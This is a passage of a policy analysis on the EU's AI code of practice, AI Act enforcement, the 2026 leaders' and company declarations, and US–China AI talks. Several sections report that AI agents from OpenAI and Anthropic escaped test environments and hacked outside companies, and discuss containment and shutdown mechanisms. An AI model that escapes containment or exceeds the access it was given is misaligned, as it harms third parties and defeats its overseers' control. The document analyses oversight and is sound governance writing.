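- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents to the AI Office;
- protect the model and the computers that hold it from attack.

The law does not specify which tests to run, what result should stop a release or when outsiders should check the work. Safety researchers had been studying these questions, and the code gave them an unusually direct way to provide answers.

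### Thirteen experts and three drafts

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) credits the text to 13 independent experts, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The experts chaired or vice-chaired four working groups, three of which worked on safety. Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical ways to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna, led the one on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the one on governance. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, and Daniel Privitera. Privitera had been a lead writer of Bengio's international safety report, so some of the people who wrote the shared assessments also helped write the rules.

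They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields (2025), and the final code on 10 July 2025. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) includes a letter asking participants for written comments by the end of March.

The final safety chapter names four risks that companies must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first draft had also included large-scale discrimination, but the March draft moved it to a list of risks that companies only had to consider. Several members of parliament who had worked on the Act objected. The final version still requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights when they decide which other risks to assess.

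The drafters kept the requirement for outside testing, although companies had argued that the Act did not require it. Independent evaluators must normally test a new model with systemic risk. A company can skip this if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if the company looks early for a qualified evaluator and cannot find one. Either exception could become a loophole if the AI Office does not check how companies use it.

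Companies also kept the power to set their own limits on risk. Each one defines levels of dangerous capability, decides what risk is acceptable at each level, and promises not to proceed if the risk is unacceptable. Suppose two companies have identical models that solve 18 of 40 hacking exercises, or 45%. One company requires extra safeguards at 40% and the other at 60%, so only the first has to act. But with so few exercises, the margin of error is about 15 points either way, and the models' true success rate could be close to 60%. The code asks for a safety margin, but each company chooses how large that margin is. The score can also depend heavily on the test settings, as the joint testing exercises showed.

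### Who signed, and what signing changes

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two of the leading Chinese developers, are not on the list either.

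A company has the same legal duties whether or not it signs the code. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted adherence to the code as an adequate way for signatories to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means and may face closer scrutiny, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2025) explains. If a signatory ignores the code, the Commission can fine it only for breaching the Act, but may consider the company's commitments under the code when setting the amount.

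The code is therefore voluntary in form, but a company that sells a top model in Europe has a strong reason to follow it. The code resembles the Basel capital rules in that respect.

### The complaint about industry influence

In April 2025 two groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained that the drafting favoured large AI companies. Model developers had been invited to separate workshops with the chairs. Most other participants had to rely on written comments and large online meetings, where they could vote for the questions they wanted answered.

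The Commission had announced the workshops in advance and justified them by saying that these companies would be the ones applying the code. It also points out that independent experts drafted the code, with contributions from academics, safety researchers, copyright holders and civil society groups.

Both sides are partly right. The companies had better access, and they kept the right to set their own risk limits, which may be the most important concession. Banks won something similar when supervisors accepted their internal models. But the companies also lost important arguments, including the one over outside testing, which stayed in the text. The US government objected to the draft in April 2025, and in early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in parts of the Act. The duties for general-purpose models still began on time. Meta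 did not sign the text, which suggests that industry did not control it.

The treatment of discrimination is harder to interpret. Companies wanted a shorter list of risks, but the four that remained were also the ones many safety researchers cared about most, and they overlap substantially with the red lines that Bengio and others had signed in Beijing. A chair who agreed with the companies that other laws should cover discrimination might have made the same change without any lobbying.

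### One idea, from research paper to legal duty

The rule on testing for dangerous capabilities shows the researchers' contribution most clearly. In May 2023, *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, a paper by 21 researchers, proposed that developers test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by carrying out cyberattacks, and whether it was inclined to. Developers would then consider the results when deciding whether to continue training the model and whether to release it.

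| Date | Text | What it asked of companies | Cost of ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | research paper | test for dangerous capabilities during training and before release | none |
| July 2023 | promises by seven companies to the White House | have insiders and outsiders test models before release, including for biological and cyber risks | bad publicity |
| May 2024 | promises by 16 companies at the Seoul summit | set risk thresholds, and do not develop or deploy a model that cannot be kept below them | bad publicity |
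| July 2025 | EU code of practice | test for four named risks, normally with outside evaluators, and report to the AI Office | harder to show compliance with the Act |
| August 2025 | AI Act duties begin | evaluate models by state-of-the-art methods and reduce systemic risks | fines, from August 2026 |

Bengio and Anderljung co-wrote the paper and later helped write the code, so the link between the two rests on shared authors as well as similar wording. This is the strongest evidence so far that safety researchers have contributed to binding rules on AI.

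But companies were involved from the start. The paper's lead author worked at Google DeepMind, and others came from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI had already let outsiders test GPT-4 for some dangerous abilities before releasing it in March 2023. A rule is easier to pass when the leading companies already do much of what it requires. Before the chairs started work, legislators had also agreed on the basic duty to evaluate models. If the code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself, though they would probably have come later and been less detailed.

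### Powers without access

The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand evaluations of a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its developer, wherever the company is based. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* notes that refusing a request for information is itself punishable. Officials can also question staff and order changes, according to JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026), and employees can report suspected violations confidentially.

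The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion, and one with a turnover of €100 million up to €15 million.

Officials have found it harder to get access to the models. The Next Web reported in the summer of 2026 that the AI Office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some of the most advanced ones, including Anthropic's Mythos, which the company had restricted to selected partners. Britain had no comparable law, but its AI Security Institute had tested Mythos directly, according to The Decoder. The institute relied on a voluntary relationship with Anthropic and had built up technical staff whom developers found useful. The EU had put more effort into legal powers, which are of limited use until officials can examine a model themselves.

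### Does the Act cover an accident during testing?

In late July 2026, days before the new powers took effect, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the Commission was already talking to both by 31 July. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

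By October the AI Office was investigating how OpenAI and Anthropic test and contain their models. On 6 December, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still studying the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month.

The companies may have a legal defence. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. This exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines such testing as deliberately trying out a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. An agent that escapes from a simulated environment does not fit that definition very well.

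The argument for applying the Act is at least as good. Developers of models with systemic risk must reduce risks that stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. It would be odd for the law to include that word but cover nothing that happens in a developer's own tests. The exclusion is also much weaker if the model was already on sale during the test. A separate problem is that the hacks happened before the Commission could impose fines, although the companies' duties had applied since August 2025.

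The outcome matters beyond these two companies because testing for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous. Evaluators sometimes have to give a model hacking tools and encourage it to use them. If the exclusion covers these accidents, the Act will require companies to run such tests but will barely regulate how safely they run them on models they have not yet released.

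## AI incidents, leaders' calls and US–China talks, May to December 2026

The accidents that led the EU to question OpenAI and Anthropic also changed the politics of AI elsewhere. AI agents had got out of their test environments and entered outside systems, and few governments outside the EU had rules to prevent a repeat. Between September and November 2026, political leaders, companies and scientists produced four joint texts on controlling advanced AI, and the United States and China set up an official dialogue. Neither the texts nor the dialogue has created a legal obligation so far.

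### Four joint texts and a deadline

The first text appeared on 21 September. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) carries 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. (Frontier models are the most capable ones of their time.) The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia, Kenya, South Africa and Singapore. They made three requests:

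- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
- Governments should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and help countries in every region to get expertise and trusted evaluations.
- UN members should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

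This call is weaker than it sounds. The leaders asked companies for mandatory testing, although only a legislature or regulator can make a test mandatory. They asked UN members only to "explore" a new institution. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. But not signing did not always mean opposition. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming G20 presidency.

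The White House preferred promises from companies. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026), they promised to monitor what their models can do, give oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking, accept outside audits and have a board committee review progress. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. President Trump called the commitment "morally binding" but announced no way of enforcing it, and he still opposed federal legislation. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

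The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The companies will choose and presumably pay them, and the published commitments include no common test, so two auditors could reach different verdicts on very similar models.

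On 13 October about 400 scientists from 34 countries replied, in effect, that voluntary promises were not enough. They called for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks, as Reuters (2026) reported in *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*. Developers would at first have to isolate such models from outside networks, under independent oversight. The body would also keep a registry of significant security incidents and eventually make it public.

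Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the letter, but Yann LeCun did not. He has argued that the incidents mainly reflected engineering failures, not a threat to human existence. His objection is weaker against this letter than against a call to slow AI development, because containment is an engineering problem. Someone who thinks AI will never escape human control can still want a test environment that a model cannot leave. A few days before the letter, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said the AI Act was enough to handle rogue AI. Whether it is depends on whether the Act covers accidents during testing, which lawyers dispute.

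The fourth text came from a meeting that President Macron hosted in Paris on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone to the list but omits one company, Sakana AI. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion.

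The most specific promise in the Paris Call is that developers will build mechanisms to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". This covers the period before a model goes on sale, when it is unclear how far the EU's law applies. Other promises are looser. Developers will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The signatories will publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format. They also committed to information sharing, incident reporting and early warning systems, but left open whether these need a new cooperation mechanism. The declaration sets no common limits on risk, and CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that it was too weak.

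The official versions even differ on verification. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text include it among the areas where participants saw an urgent need for results. In the Canadian text, the same sentence ends with risk management and leaves out verification. The difference may only reflect a late edit, but a binding agreement would need verification most.

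Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. Al Jazeera (2026) reported the speech in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. Guterres cannot oblige any country to start negotiating. A deadline did help the test ban negotiators after 1995, but their governments had agreed to it themselves and were already negotiating a treaty.

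### Who decides what Britain can test

While these leaders were asking for independent testing, Britain's AI Security Institute, the best-known government tester, was losing access to new models. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior official told Politico that this was the policy for every new frontier model, "because they're American companies".

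The White House had a security reason. A model that is good at finding software weaknesses may find them in American systems, and officials wanted to secure those systems before partners received the model. Anthropic appears to have complied. It did not give its Mythos 5.1 model to the British institute and announced that only certain American organisations had access.

The administration changed its mind less than three weeks after the request became public. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

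The episode exposes a serious weakness in the institutes' Network, because agreed testing methods are not much use to an institute that has no model to test. Bloomberg describes the British institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, and American companies had for years let it test models before release. A request with no known legal force still stopped at least one test. Britain had no right of access it could assert, even though both it and the United States belong to the Network. Smaller members have less to offer developers and would probably find it harder to regain access.

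Even a short delay can leave too little time to finish testing a model before release. Suppose a developer finishes a model eight weeks before launch, and a full British evaluation takes six weeks. If an American review takes up the first four weeks, the British team must either skip a third of its work or finish two weeks after launch.

Dependence can also affect what testers publish, because an institute that will later need a company's consent has a reason to soften an embarrassing report. Nothing in this episode suggests that the British institute did so, but it would be hard for an outsider to tell.

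The reversal is mildly encouraging because it suggests the administration saw some benefit in British testing, or at least little harm. But access still depends on permission from Washington and the companies, and either could withdraw it.

### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. Trump went to Beijing in May, Xi came to Washington in September, and they planned to meet in Shenzhen in November and later in Miami, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). The early signs for cooperation on AI were poor. In June, Bessent was still describing China getting ahead as America's "biggest risk" on AI, as Seth (2026) reported in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*.

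By September Bessent was also leading the American side of the talks. On 20 September he proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. The two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) called the talks the countries' first AI dialogue, although their officials had already met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024.

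The Washington summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026). It produced two written statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. The White House announced a dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China's State Council used almost the same words a day later, which suggests that officials had negotiated the wording. The main difference is that the American text refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

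On 10 November Bessent went further, saying in a speech in New York that he expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange would bring the official talks close to the work of the safety institutes.

After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him referring first to "any military decisions" and later to "major military action" and a "major military operation". A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would break the first version of the agreement but might not break the others.

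Voice of America (2026), in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, found that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. China's account, quoted by Thorbecke (2026) in *The AI arms race has a new front*, was broader and vaguer, saying that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Two days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Geneva weapons talks adopted a mandate that did not mention prohibitions. The United States was among the governments that resisted stronger wording.

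| Subject | Where the commitment appears | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue | both governments' statements, September | what either side must do as a result |
| Incident channel | both governments' statements, September | who staffs it, what triggers an alert, what happens next |
| Exchange of testing practices | Bessent's speech, November | which tests and which agencies |
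| Humans in military decisions | Bessent's remarks after Shenzhen | which decisions, and what counts as involvement |

### What would trigger an alert?

The incident channel is the most concrete item, but the governments have published few details about it. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The American safety institute, which tests advanced models, would be an obvious candidate for the technical work. But an alert about an attack in progress might need to go to military or cybersecurity staff, who can act within minutes. China has no single counterpart to either the institute or those staff.

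Deciding what should trigger an alert is a technical problem that experts could help with. Suppose American developers record 1,000 events a year in which an AI system does something unauthorised, and five of them could harm China. A rule that catches 90% of these serious events but also flags 10% of the others would produce about 104 alerts a year, of which only four or five would be serious. Chinese officials would soon stop paying attention. If the rule flagged 1% of the other events instead, there would be about 14 alerts, and nearly a third would be serious. Choosing a rule requires a shared definition of an incident and some data on past incidents.

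Each government would also have to report on its own companies. An early warning might tell a rival how capable a new model is, or which security hole it used. But silence could be dangerous if the rival mistook a runaway agent for a deliberate attack. Both countries gain from avoiding that mistake, so setting up the channel looks more like choosing a common standard than like the race. That is probably why they agreed on it first.

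The US and China continued to compete over AI during the talks. On 16 November, three days before the presidents met, the US Commerce Department took further steps to restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said American companies had to keep their lead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

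### Documented influence and resemblance

The Paris Call contains the clearest written link between the networks and these texts. Its signatories named the institutes' Network and recognised that it could help make evaluation methods and results "more comparable and accessible". They also listed the safety promises that companies made in Seoul in 2024 among the work they were building on. Nine governments have therefore acknowledged the institutes' joint work as useful. This shows that the work influenced the Call, but the Call is non-binding and the passage is mostly about what the Network might do next.

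People who took part in both the technical and political work are also easy to find. Bengio chaired the international scientific assessment, led one of the groups that drafted the EU's code and signed statements in the unofficial dialogues. He then signed the October letter, and his organisation LawZero endorsed the Paris Call. These roles show that he had access to the people writing political texts, but not what, if anything, he changed in those texts.

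It is harder to judge whether scientists influenced the leaders' call. Its third request, for an institution that could enable verification and respond when models cross thresholds, resembles what Chinese and Western scientists had proposed in Venice and Shanghai. But thresholds and international agencies were common ideas by 2026, and the leaders cited no expert body as the source of theirs. The leaders did include among their reasons warnings from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace the management of risks, but they put the recent incidents first. The October letter cannot have influenced the leaders, since it came three weeks after their call.

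In April, scientists meeting in London said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate on AI-enabled cyberattacks, and five months later the two governments agreed on an incident channel. That similarity is the only evidence that the scientists influenced the talks, and no public document connects their meeting to the agreement. The Treasury secretary led the American side, and officials who had just watched AI agents break into outside systems had little need for scientists to suggest a warning line.

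The networks' tests have had no visible effect on the four joint texts, none of which includes a test, a score or a numerical threshold from any source. By contrast, the 1994 sulphur protocol and the test ban treaty both contained numbers from experts' work. The leaders who want states to meet when a model crosses a threshold have not specified the threshold, and the institutes have not yet agreed on one to offer them.

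Network membership is also a poor guide to what a government wanted. Five of the Network's ten members signed the leaders' call: Australia, Canada, Kenya, Singapore and the EU. Four appear on the Dutch list for the Paris Call: Britain, Canada, France and Japan. Only Canada signed both, and South Korea and the United States signed neither. Norway, a non-member, headed the list of leaders in September and also signed in Paris. The numbers are small, and EU countries such as Finland take part in the Network through the EU. Still, if joint testing had strongly changed what governments wanted, the Network's members would probably have stood out more.

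The order of events supports the crisis explanation for the timing. Scientists in the dialogues had recommended independent audits in October 2023 and, by July 2025, an international body to coordinate verification, but the leaders' call came about eight weeks after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies. Wilkinson and colleagues at Chatham House had expected something like this, with a failure prompting action after earlier warnings had not. Experts seem to have supplied much of the vocabulary for the response. But the incidents of 2026 have not so far been bad enough to produce an enforceable agreement between the United States and China.

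### Can experts keep up?

All the earlier networks had more time. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Its November 2026 analysis, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, found that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on METR's mostly software-related tasks, or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

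The table converts the time that earlier work took into doublings at that rate.

| Work | Time taken | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Institutes' Network, first joint test to first best practice document (2024–26) | 20 months | 5–6 |
| Ozone, Vienna Convention to Montreal Protocol (1985–87) | 30 months | 8 |
| EU AI Act, first draft to first duties for general-purpose models (2021–25) | 52 months | 14 |
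| Bank supervisors, first meeting to capital accord (1975–88) | about 13 years | 45 |
| Seismologists, first session to adoption of the treaty (1976–96) | about 20 years | 67 |

The trend should not be extrapolated for 20 years, but if it held for even 30 months, the time the ozone negotiators took, the length of tasks that models can do would grow more than 300 times. It would go from 27 hours to about 8,700, or more than four years of full-time work. By the time experts had agreed how to test today's models, governments would be dealing with those far more capable ones. The US House of Representatives has already had this problem. Its speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that technological progress and a lack of consensus had "rendered obsolete" the proposals of the House's AI task force, according to Duball.

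The usual reply is that experts can prepare methods before governments ask for them. The test ban supports this, because the seismic network, which experts had prepared, was ready well before the treaty's other three monitoring networks. Even unfinished preparation can help in a crisis. In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments wanted an incident channel quickly. The OECD had published a definition of an AI incident in 2024, but no joint group of American and Chinese experts had tested a definition on past cases. If one had, the presidents could have approved a trigger for using the channel as well as the channel itself.

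How well the reply works depends on the method. A register of chips and rules for keeping records, reporting uncertainty and giving inspectors access do not depend much on how capable a model is. An agreed definition of an incident should also last for years. Containment standards are in between, because a more capable model may find weaknesses that an earlier one missed. Test questions go out of date fastest, and so would any thresholds based on them. An AI agreement could schedule regular reviews of its thresholds, as the ozone treaty did for its limits.

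The physics of an underground explosion also stayed the same for the 20 years the seismologists worked on it, an advantage that no review schedule can give AI evaluators. Evaluators cannot fully check a test for an ability that no model has yet. AI may speed up their work, for example by writing test software, but they would then depend partly on the systems they are supposed to assess. They also have to keep replacing their tests. At METR's rate, models would go from completing half of a set of 27-hour tasks to completing half of a set of 100-hour tasks in about seven months, so an institute that wrote a 100-hour test in November 2026 would need a harder one by the following summer.
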